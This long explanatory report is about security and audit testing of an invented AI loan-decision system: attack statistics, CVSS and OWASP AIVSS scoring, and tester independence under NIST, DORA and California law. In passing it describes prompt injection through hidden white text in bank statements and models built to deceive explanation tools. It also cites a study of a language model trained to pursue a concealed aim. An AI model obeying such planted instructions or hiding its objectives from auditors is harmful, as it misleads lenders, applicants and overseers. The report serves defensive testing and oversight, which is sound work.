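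Honest applicants need to know the reasons for a decision so they can correct an error, prepare an appeal or decide whether to apply again. The California bill would protect their chance to correct errors and appeal. These experiments offer little support for withholding the lender's main reasons on security grounds, although they measured copying, and a fraudster may want only a hint about what to forge. Whether to disclose exact thresholds is a harder question because they help both honest applicants and fraudsters more. It would be better for the lender to keep giving reasons and verify applicants' income, since a fraudster gains little from knowing the salary requirement if he can't fake a salary.

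Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how much an explanation helps an attacker by comparing the same attacker with and without it. Two equally skilled teams of testers could each submit 30 forged applications to the isolated copy, but only one team would receive the refusal letters. If that team obtained nine loans and the other eight, the letters would be nearly harmless. If it obtained 20 and the other eight, that would be a finding, and the lender could repeat the test with less exact letters to see which details caused the difference.

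The testers should also try to exploit the appeals process. They could submit a forged employer's letter after a refusal, or resubmit the same appeal until it reaches a more lenient reviewer. They could also use the right to correct data to request a change to another applicant's income in the lender's records. The system fails if staff overturn a refusal based on an unchecked document or change a record without confirming who asked. Staff can prevent most of this by calling the employer on a number they found independently, keeping repeated appeals together and checking the identity of anyone who requests a correction.

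Explanations can also expose a customer's private data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructs this data from the customer's SHAP values and has been demonstrated on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The lender should therefore protect detailed explanations as carefully as the customer's application.

### Models built to mislead explanation tools

The attacker can be the system's own developer. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a biased model that looks harmless to both of these explanation tools. The tools query the model with artificially altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The model in the paper detected those records and based its answers to them on an innocuous feature, while for real people it used a sensitive one, such as race. An auditor who relied on the explanations would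 see only the innocuous feature.

*SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to stop the attack. It compares its results with those of Slack and colleagues on the COMPAS data. A new explanation tool can help, but the lender's testers can also check more directly by changing only the applicant's postcode in real records and seeing whether the decision changes. If it often does, but the postcode almost never appears in the explanations, the explanations have failed. The testers can also look for code that treats artificial records differently. The developer shouldn't choose the test records, since it could prepare the model for those as well.

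### Reviewers under pressure

An applicant whom the model refuses can still get a loan by persuading a reviewer. She can do this without technical skill, using a plausible story or a queue so long that nobody has time to check her file. Suppose the invented lender refuses 40% of applications, about 760 a week, and its reviewers have 76 hours a week between them, or six minutes per file. Someone who submits another 760 applications that the model will refuse cuts that to three minutes. A caller who says that her landlord will evict her today can similarly reduce the time a reviewer spends on a single file.

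Research suggests that people do not automatically accept a computer's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites reports that people frequently override recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which covers 27 months of recruitment, recruiters reduced but did not remove the gender bias in an algorithm's recommendations.

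The 7% is probably a poor guide to the lender's reviewers, though. Those participants made a prediction before they saw the advice, whereas the lender's reviewers see the score before they form a view. Also, nobody was trying to rush or deceive the participants. The lender has to measure its own reviewers, and the testers can do this by mixing seeded cases, which are files with a known correct answer, into the normal queue.

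The testers need some files in which the refusal is right and the applicant has added forged evidence, and others in which the refusal is wrong, perhaps because the language model misread a genuine salary. Without the second kind, a reviewer could get a perfect score by upholding every refusal without reading the file. The testers assign similar files at random to different conditions, as in these invented results.

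| Condition | Forged files: refusal upheld | Wrongful refusals: overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Twice as many files | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Applicant calls and demands an answer today | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Screen shows a score of 10.2% instead of 14% | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

If the lender had required at least 15 correct decisions out of 20 in both columns, its reviewers would have passed only in a normal week. The overloaded reviewers mostly upheld refusals, which stopped forgeries but left honest applicants without a loan. Urgency and a score close to the cut-off had the opposite effect and helped the fraudsters. System logs would record whether reviewers opened the statements and for how long, which would help to distinguish a mistake made after careful review from a decision based on the score alone.

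The lender should use the results to change the process, not to punish individual staff, who might start looking for test files if they feared punishment. The lender could limit the number of files per reviewer per day, send urgent requests to a second person and require proof of income before anyone overturns a refusal. It could also hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. Hiding the score altogether might make decisions less accurate, because another experiment in *Man and machine* found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than those who did not.

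The last row of the table also matters for forgeries that fail against the model. A false salary that lowers a score from 14% to 10.2% still leads to a refusal, so a test of the model alone would record it as harmless. But the reviewer who opens that file sees an applicant who only just missed the cut-off. Testers should therefore send such near misses to human review before counting them as failed attacks.

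## How many attempts a test needs and how to rate a finding

In the invented test of human review, staff upheld 17 of 20 correct refusals in a normal week and 11 of 20 when the applicant demanded an answer that day. If urgency had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. For the drop from 16 to 7 corrected refusals among overloaded staff, the figure is about 1%, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

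A language model may also read the same forged statement differently on two runs. After a single successful attempt, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and after a single failure, anywhere from 0% to 97.5%. One success proves that the attack can work, but the lender can't tell from it whether a fraudster would typically need one attempt or 40.

For this reason, OWASP tells testers of AI agents to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want a record of the failure boundaries, the conditions beyond which the attack stops working. For the forged salary, the boundary might be the highest genuine score at which the forgery still turns a refusal into an approval.

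### Success rates and their margins

The attack success rate is the share of attempts under stated conditions that cause the defined failure. The forged salary worked in 18 of 20 runs, or 90%. Testers should report this figure with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

The best-known formula for the range is *p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of attempts. It works badly here. For 18 successes in 20 it gives 77% to 103%, and for no successes in 20 it gives a margin of zero, as if 20 failures proved that the attack could never work. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

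*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96

For the forged salary, this gives 70% to 97%. If the attack had worked in 180 of 200 runs, the range would be 85% to 93%, so ten times as many attempts make the range only about a third as wide. The lender doesn't need much precision for this finding, because a forgery that works 70% of the time is as urgent as one that works 97% of the time. Precision matters more when the success rate is close to zero.

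### When every attempt fails

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, testers look for the *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

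If testers upload 300 statements with hidden instructions and the system refuses every loan, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would still fail about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
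|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column gives the worst case that the test cannot rule out, and the true risk may be far lower. Still, 20 clean attempts give almost no assurance against an attacker who can keep trying. The lender should first decide how many tries a realistic attacker would get, then calculate how many clean attempts the test needs. Keeping the chance in the last column at 5% takes about 2,900 clean attempts. If the isolated copy handles one application every ten seconds, the test will run for about eight hours.

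The lender cannot test human reviewers on that many cases. At six minutes per file, 2,900 seeded cases would take all the reviewers' time for almost four weeks. The lender has to accept a wide interval for these tests and rely more on safeguards that do not depend on a reviewer's attention, such as confirming income with the employer.

### Comparing two versions

The lender may also want to know whether an attack works more often on this month's model than on last month's. The number of attempts needed on each version is roughly

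*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. Telling a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 attempts on each version. A rise from 20% to 40% takes only about 80, although the rate doubles in both cases.

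With 300 attempts on each version, the lender would miss the rise from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time. "The new version shows no significant increase" therefore means little unless the report also states how large an increase the test could have detected.

Running the same files on both versions can save a lot of work, because the testers need to look only at files whose outcome changed. In the best case, where every attack that worked before still works, about 400 files are enough to detect the same rise. Weekly comparisons at the 5% significance level produce two or three false alarms a year even if the success rate never changes. Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss a slow rise, so the testers should keep one older version as a fixed reference.

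### When the formulas fail

All of these calculations require independent attempts, but attempts in a security test are often similar. The invented scoring model returns the same score every time it receives the same 50 values, so 300 repetitions of one record count as one attempt. The language model's output varies between runs, but 30 runs on one applicant's statement mostly measure how it handles that statement.

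A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per file and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one file are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 300 attempts were 30 runs on each of ten files and *ρ* were 0.5, they would count as about 19 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be roughly 15% instead of 1%. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from the results when every run fails, so using many different files and running each one a few times is safer.

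The assumption also fails when testers learn as they go. If a tester fails 299 times, adjusts the hidden sentence after each failure and succeeds on the 300th attempt, the final sentence might have a success rate of 90% rather than one in 300. The first 299 attempts show roughly how much effort the search took. To measure how well the final sentence works, testers need to make new attempts with it.

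Chance can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose testers try 200 wordings 20 times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 5%. About three of them will succeed at least four times by chance, and so appear to work 20% of the time or more. Testers should rerun the best wording on files not used to choose it before reporting it.

Averaging over all wordings is just as misleading, because an attacker will use the one that works. OWASP makes a similar point about attacks that fail when reworded. This fragility mostly deters people who make no effort, so it should have little influence on the rating of a severe attack.

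A clean result holds only for the tested scenarios, because no formula covers attacks that nobody thought of. The rule of three applies only to further attempts of the kind the testers made, so 3,000 failed attempts with white text reveal nothing about a custom font. The gradient attack that found no weakness in five credit models would probably have found none in a larger sample either. The report could put a clean result this way: "No approvals in 300 attempts, using 300 different statements and 25 wordings of a hidden instruction, on the versions listed; upper bound 1% for attacks of this kind."

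### Severity under CVSS

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm each successful attempt does. Most organisations rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 that, according to SecurityWeek, reflects its technical severity. In version 4.0, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*.

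In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, an assessor picks a category for each of 11 base metrics, and a lookup table turns the combination into a score. Five metrics describe the attack, including whether it works over a network and what access the attacker needs first. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent system" affected as a result. Human safety can count as a subsequent system.

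The applicant who gets an $8,000 loan by hiding a sentence in her bank statement attacks over the internet with an ordinary applicant's account. The attack needs no special conditions and no help from anyone else. If the assessor treats the loan system as one system, nothing leaks, nothing stops working, and the loss of integrity is low because one decision is wrong. This combination scores 5.3, or medium. Another assessor could reasonably rate the loss of integrity as high, since the system's whole purpose is to approve the right loans, and would arrive at a higher score.

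CVSS measures how easily an outsider can reach the flaw, which is useful for ranking it against a weak password or an unpatched server. But it can count a wrong decision only as a loss of integrity, the same category as an incomplete log file. The base score also has no entry for a measured success rate or the number of people affected. If someone uses a planted payment reference to get one applicant refused, and later uses it against 400, the score does not change.

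According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), CVSS 4.0 introduced supplemental metrics for safety, recovery and response effort, among others. These add context without changing the score, and a refused loan would hardly count as a safety harm, which in CVSS means physical injury. CVSS's environmental metrics do change the score, but NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes them as reflecting the impact on "a particular organization", which in the loan system is the lender rather than the applicant.

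FIRST stresses that CVSS is more than its base score, and it introduced separate labels to show which metrics a score includes. But many readers see only the base score, because NVD doesn't publish assessments of the other metrics. A lender that sorts its findings by base score alone would probably rank wrongful decisions too low.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the AI system can do. This is based on the premise that a flaw does more damage in a system that acts on its own than in one that only displays information. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version to 19 March 2026.

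Assessors give each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the values for the hidden sentence in the invented loan system.

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The system pays out approved loans without human sign-off |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can fetch bureau records and release payments, within fixed limits |
| Natural language | 0.5 | The language model takes figures from text, but the text does not choose the system's actions |
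| Context | 0.5 | The decision draws only on the applicant's own file |
| Variable behaviour | 0.5 | The same statement can produce different figures, always in a fixed format |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs contain the figures but no reason for them |
| Memory, changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 each | The language model has none of these |

The values add up to 3.5. The assessor then calculates an uplift, which fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

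*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor*

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it works, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. The testers have a working attack (0.97) and the lender has no effective safeguard (1.00), so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.35 × 0.97 × 1.00, or about 1.6. The final score is 6.9, which is still just within the medium range. If another assessor gave opacity a 1 instead of 0.5, the score would be 7.1, which is high.

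OWASP warns users not to average these scores or rank findings within a band by their decimals, because going from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. But it treats a difference that crosses a band boundary as meaningful. The loan example shows that a small difference in scoring can move a finding into another band, so an assessor should report the ten values and say whether changing one of them would change the band.

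The formula also allows the system's capabilities to outweigh the harm. A nearly harmless flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would score 9.7 in an agent with the maximum value for every factor. OWASP's example of an assistant that slowly drifts into giving inaccurate answers rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP sensibly treats such a jump as a reason to restrict what the agent may do before working on the flaw itself, but the jump also makes the score a poor measure of harm to people. The weights are also untested. OWASP chose the 0.67 by consensus, calls it provisional and intends to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

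AIVSS does not fit many decision systems well. OWASP wrote it for agents that set and pursue goals and act through external tools, but the loan system's language model only reads documents. Most of the AIVSS factors would not apply to a forged salary that deceives the scoring model. The lender can use AIVSS for a second rating of findings that involve the language model, but the lender still needs a way to account for harm to applicants.

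### Harm to people

Three more factors would cover most of what both scores leave out. The lender should agree on the thresholds with its testers before the test, for the same reason it writes down its objectives in advance. The thresholds below are invented.

| Factor | What the testers record | Raises the rating by one band if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people affected | Applicants the attack could reach before the lender would notice | It exceeds 100 |
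| Reversibility | Time needed to correct the decision, and losses that a correction would not restore | Correction takes over 30 days or leaves a serious loss |
| Concentration | The attack's effect on each group | One group's rate of wrong decisions is at least twice another's |

The hidden sentence starts at medium. The lender bears the loss and will probably never recover the $8,000, so the rating rises to high. If the planted payment reference also starts at medium and could affect 400 applicants, that number alone raises its rating to high. An appeal can overturn each refusal within 30 days, but by then an applicant who needed the money for a deposit may have lost the flat. This raises the rating again, to critical, even though each refusal looks minor on its own.

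The number of people affected depends on how quickly the lender notices the attack. OWASP advises testers to consider whether a successful attack triggers an alert and how fast the organisation would respond. If the lender noticed a sudden rise in refusals within a day, the planted reference might affect ten people instead of 400. The testers should check that the alert works before they lower the rating.

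To measure concentration, the testers need a separate success rate for each group. Suppose the planted reference gets 40 of 1,000 test applicants wrongly refused, a rate of 4%. If 36 of them are among the 500 who submitted statements in Spanish and four are among the other 500, the rates are 7.2% and 0.8%, a serious problem that the average doesn't show. Measuring each group separately also requires more attempts. If 300 attempts are spread evenly over six groups, each group gets 50, and a group with no wrongful refusals in the test could still have a true rate of almost 6%.

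Raising a rating by whole bands is crude, and a lender that dislikes the results could set its thresholds too high for any finding to reach. A weighted formula would look more exact, but someone would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals equal one stolen loan. OWASP is working on a companion to AIVSS based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which uses a decision tree to get from a few questions to an action. That approach suits decision systems better than another number between 0 and 10, because one of the questions can be "could this refusal make someone lose their home?" Whichever method the lender chooses, the report should show the three factors separately beside the rating, so a reader who weighs them differently can reach a different conclusion.

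## Who is independent enough to test, and what access they need

Testers use judgement in deciding which attacks to try, when to stop and how to rate what they find. A tester who hopes the lender will hire her again has a reason to be lenient, and one who helped build the system may not see what is wrong with it. An outsider with no ties to the lender or the developer avoids both problems, but may spend half of a two-week test learning how the system works. The lender therefore has to decide how independent its testers should be and how much access to give them.

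### The parts of independence

"Independent" often just means "from another company", which leaves out a good deal. Independence has at least five parts:

- no role in building or running the system;
- no stake in the result;
- a reporting line that bypasses the managers responsible for the system;
- control over the scope of the test and the publication of its results;
- no sale of the repair.

The table applies them to five kinds of tester. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a contract can change many of them.

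| Tester | Role in the system | Stake in the result | Reports to | Scope and publication | Sale of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | None, if it works apart from the developers | Depends on the same employer for pay and promotion | Management, or the board's audit committee | Management decides | No, but colleagues may have to do the work |
| Hired firm | Usually none | Wants the next contract | Whoever commissioned the test | Client decides | Often |
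| Accredited firm | Usually none | Wants the next contract, but could lose its accreditation | Whoever commissioned the test | Client decides, within the scheme's rules | Often, unless the scheme forbids it |
| Regulator | None | No fee, though a scandal could embarrass it | Government or legislature | Regulator decides, within its legal powers | No |
| Unpaid researcher | None | Gains attention from a dramatic finding | Nobody | Researcher decides, but can test only what outsiders can reach | Rarely |

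An internal team can be more independent than a hired firm in some respects. Suppose a lender's head of lending has promised the board a launch in June. If he hires an outside firm, he can limit its scope to the website and keep the report to himself. Internal testers who report to the audit committee could also test the loan decisions, and he could not suppress their findings.

Accreditation is mainly evidence of competence. The client still chooses and pays the accredited firm, so accreditation helps with the conflict of interest only if the accrediting body checks firms' work and expels those that write reports that understate problems.

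The lender also has to check whether the testers are independent of the developer and of the company that hosts the language model. A testing firm with no other connection to the lender might earn a third of its income from the developer, and the hosting company could also be a client. The testers should disclose their dealings with all three companies before they sign a contract.

### NIST and the EU's rules for finance

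In NIST's catalogue of security controls, penetration testing is control CA-8, and its enhancement CA-8(1) calls for "an independent penetration testing agent or team", as quoted in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*. NIST defines independence here as freedom from actual or perceived conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the system. An internal team can meet that standard. The organisation chooses how often to test. Its own risk assessment also guides how independent the testers must be, so an organisation that underestimates its risks may choose testers who are not independent enough. The European AI security standard also advises organisations to use independent testers.

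The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires most of them to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent but may be employees if the firm gives them enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest.

DORA is stricter about threat-led tests on live systems. Firms that authorities select normally undergo one at least every three years. They may use their own staff only if the authority approves and has checked for conflicts of interest. Someone outside the firm must still supply the intelligence about likely attackers, and external testers must carry out at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers.

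Under this schedule, a smaller bank that tests every three years and uses its own staff whenever it can has outsiders carry out a threat-led test only once in nine years. A scoring model that the developer retrains weekly would go through almost 470 versions in that time. DORA also concerns information and communication technology in general, so the test would probably include a forged bank statement only if the bank and its testers chose to add one.

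### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped to use, develop or distribute the software, or who, during the audit, work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. This definition of independence is clearer than NIST's. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't require anyone to attack the software.

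The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review calling this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 that the department had missed, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits.

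*Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, suggests why. The researchers had 155 students check 391 employers, and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it. An employer that expects a bad result can conclude that the law does not apply. Nearly all the published audits showed results better than a common threshold for suspected discrimination, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

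### California drops one duty and registers the auditors

California came close to requiring outside auditors for decision systems in general. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the April 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required developers to hire one. It would also have required deployers to commission an outside impact assessment every three years if a system affected more than 5,999 people in that time. The invented lender decides on 300,000 applications in three years, 50 times the threshold.

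In September 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan postponed her bill, AB 1018, to allow talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. When it returned in August 2026, it no longer required detailed impact assessments or outside audits, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), a notice from a business group that still opposed it. CalMatters' record shows the bill waiting for a final Senate vote on 30 August. The session ended the next day and the record shows no vote, so the bill appears to have died.

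A companion bill by the same author did pass. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates the auditors instead of the companies they audit. From 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the independence standards:

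- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though an ordinary fee does not count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they take part in the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

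The ban on evaluating one's own work restricts auditors who also sell repairs. An auditor can recommend a fix, and the law expects the report to suggest one where appropriate, but a firm that built the lender's new income check could not then audit it. The rule on taking jobs with clients is weaker. An earlier version of the bill would have kept auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start negotiating for a job the day after they finish.

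Licensed accountants and their firms automatically meet the independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules. This brings in people with long experience managing conflicts of interest, but few of them have tried to attack a system by tampering with its training data.

AB 1405 does not require anyone to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes. Neither does SB 813, which Newsom signed the same day. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. A penetration test that the invented lender commissions for its own purposes would probably not count as a covered audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes the registry as preparation in case the law later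 requires audits.

The California legislature has made some audits compulsory. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Should the law require outsiders?

Supporters of compulsory outside audits mainly point to conflicts of interest. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A lender's own testers may know that a critical finding will delay a launch or cost a colleague a bonus. They can produce a more favorable report without lying by testing only the easy cases.

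An outside tester still has a conflict of interest if the company under test picks and pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

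The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the rechecks. Someone else can also check a chimney reading by measuring again, while a penetration test depends more on the tester's imagination. Even so, the result suggests that laws like Local Law 144 leave out an important part of independence by requiring an outsider but letting the company choose one.

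The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to AB 1018 and wanted the bill to rely on self-assessments. In a letter to legislators, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), its coalition argued that many companies already assess their systems. It warned that requiring audits by law would give the few existing auditors an effective monopoly, let them inflate their fees and give them access to trade secrets without any standard of care or liability. The coalition said consumers would pay higher prices and get no extra protection.

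The worry about the supply of auditors is reasonable. If thousands of companies had to find an auditor by the same date, fees would probably rise and some firms would sell quick, shallow audits. The claim that consumers would gain nothing is much weaker, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests they would benefit. New York's experience also gives little support for self-assessment, because a department that overlooked missing public audits would find it even harder to judge assessments that companies keep private.

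Registration partly addresses the complaint about standards, but it could make the shortage worse. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered that whole estimate, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year with 100 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 with 1,000. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fees more easily than a three-person firm that specializes in attacking credit models.

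Registration does not prove that an auditor is skilled, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not a recommendation by the state. An auditor has to describe its services in up to 500 words, list the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy. But the law does require each audit team to collectively have the necessary expertise. People can also report misconduct, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does so, which could help a junior tester whose manager wants to soften a finding.

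Few firms may have the full range of skills. Paradox.ai paid for penetration tests every year, but none found the "123456" password. Sinha and colleagues' review found that published work on conventional red teams hardly overlaps with that on AI red teams. A firm that is good at breaking into servers may never have attacked a scoring model, and the reverse is just as likely.

The lender could measure how well firms find weaknesses before it signs a contract. It could plant ten weaknesses in an isolated copy of the system and give two firms three days each to find them. These could include a missing access check, a debt ratio that the software fails to recompute, and a text extractor that passes on hidden white text. If one firm finds nine and the other four, the first is probably better, although two equally good firms would differ this much by chance about 6% of the time. The lender should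 also check which weaknesses each firm missed, because a firm that found every software flaw but no model flaws would be a poor choice whatever its total.

A compulsory outside test makes most sense where a wrong decision harms someone who has no say in the contract, as with refused loans, jobs and benefits. A lender already has a financial reason to look for forged salaries, but much less reason to pay for a search for attacks that get honest applicants refused. A regulator or an industry fund could assign testers for that search, though somebody would still have to pay for enough competent people to do it.

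### How much testers need to see

The people who built a system usually know it best. In the loan system, the developer knows that the debt ratio is recomputed from other fields and that a new version goes live every week, while an outsider has to discover both. The usual remedy is to give outsiders documents, code and someone to answer questions. NIST's CA-8 describes a standard method in which testers first analyze the system with full knowledge of it, then test whether an attacker could exploit the potential weaknesses they identified.

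Companies often give testers less access than they need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send inputs and read outputs can't examine components separately and learn little about how the system will behave on inputs they did not try. Explanation methods that rely on queries alone are unreliable, and testers who find a failure get few clues about its cause or how to fix it.

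Suppose, for example, that a black-box tester submits the bank statement with the hidden sentence and the system refuses the loan. The text extractor may have dropped the sentence, or the language model may not have followed its instruction. The model may also have output a higher salary, but not one high enough to bring the score below the cut-off. These cases call for different conclusions, but the tester sees the same refusal letter in all of them.

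Casper and colleagues recommend white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning information about how the developer trained and tested the system. This information is easy to forget because it lies outside the model, but testers need it to test properly for attacks through training data. The access the invented lender's testers need depends on the attack.

| Question | Access needed beyond the public application form |
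|---|---|
| Does a forged salary lead to an approval? | An isolated copy, with the score for each attempt |
| Which changes to a record flip the decision? | The scoring model's weights, or thousands of queries that return scores, and the rules that link features |
| Does a hidden instruction work? | The text that reached the language model and the figures it returned |
| Can small repaid loans corrupt the next model? | The training table, the training code and the rules for adding loans |
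| Does the model reveal who borrowed before? | A list of people in the training data |
| Do reviewers catch forgeries under pressure? | A way to add test files to the queue, and the logs of what reviewers opened |

A later experiment supports the case for deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. But the experiment involved only four teams, whose skills may have differed, and one language model built for the exercise, so it does not show how much someone testing a credit system would gain from having its weights.

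The evidence on attacks is more mixed than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. The strongest attacks on public loan data used gradients, which require the model's weights or a good copy of the model. But in Nasr and colleagues' competition, people with limited information together broke every defence against prompt injection and jailbreaks. As with the forged salary, the lender should use both approaches. If the budget allows only one, deeper access is usually the better purchase because testers can still submit their best attacks through the form.

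Developers have fair reasons to hesitate, since a leaked scoring model would help fraudsters and a competitor could learn from the training code. Casper and colleagues answer that testers can work through restricted interfaces or on the developer's premises, under a contract that forbids disclosure. The developer of the loan system could put the model on a computer without an internet connection and check what the testers take out, but only for copies of the model and customer data. If the developer could also edit the findings, the testers would lose control over their own report.

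Withholding information can also hide a weakness. The early text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025) let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they gave auditors, but they had to tell the auditor what they had withheld and why. AB 1405 similarly requires the auditor's report to describe material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. The invented lender should ask for these disclosures in any test. A reader learns far more from "We requested the training table on 3 March and the developer refused" than from "training data was out of scope".

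Testers who depend on the developer for access can also lose some independence. The developer might supply a copy with a stricter cut-off than the live system, or suggest that the testers concentrate on the system's strongest defences. A simple way to check that the copy matches the live system is to compare hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file) of the model and settings on each. The developer's staff can answer questions, but the testers should choose the cases, and someone at the lender should record every request and reply.

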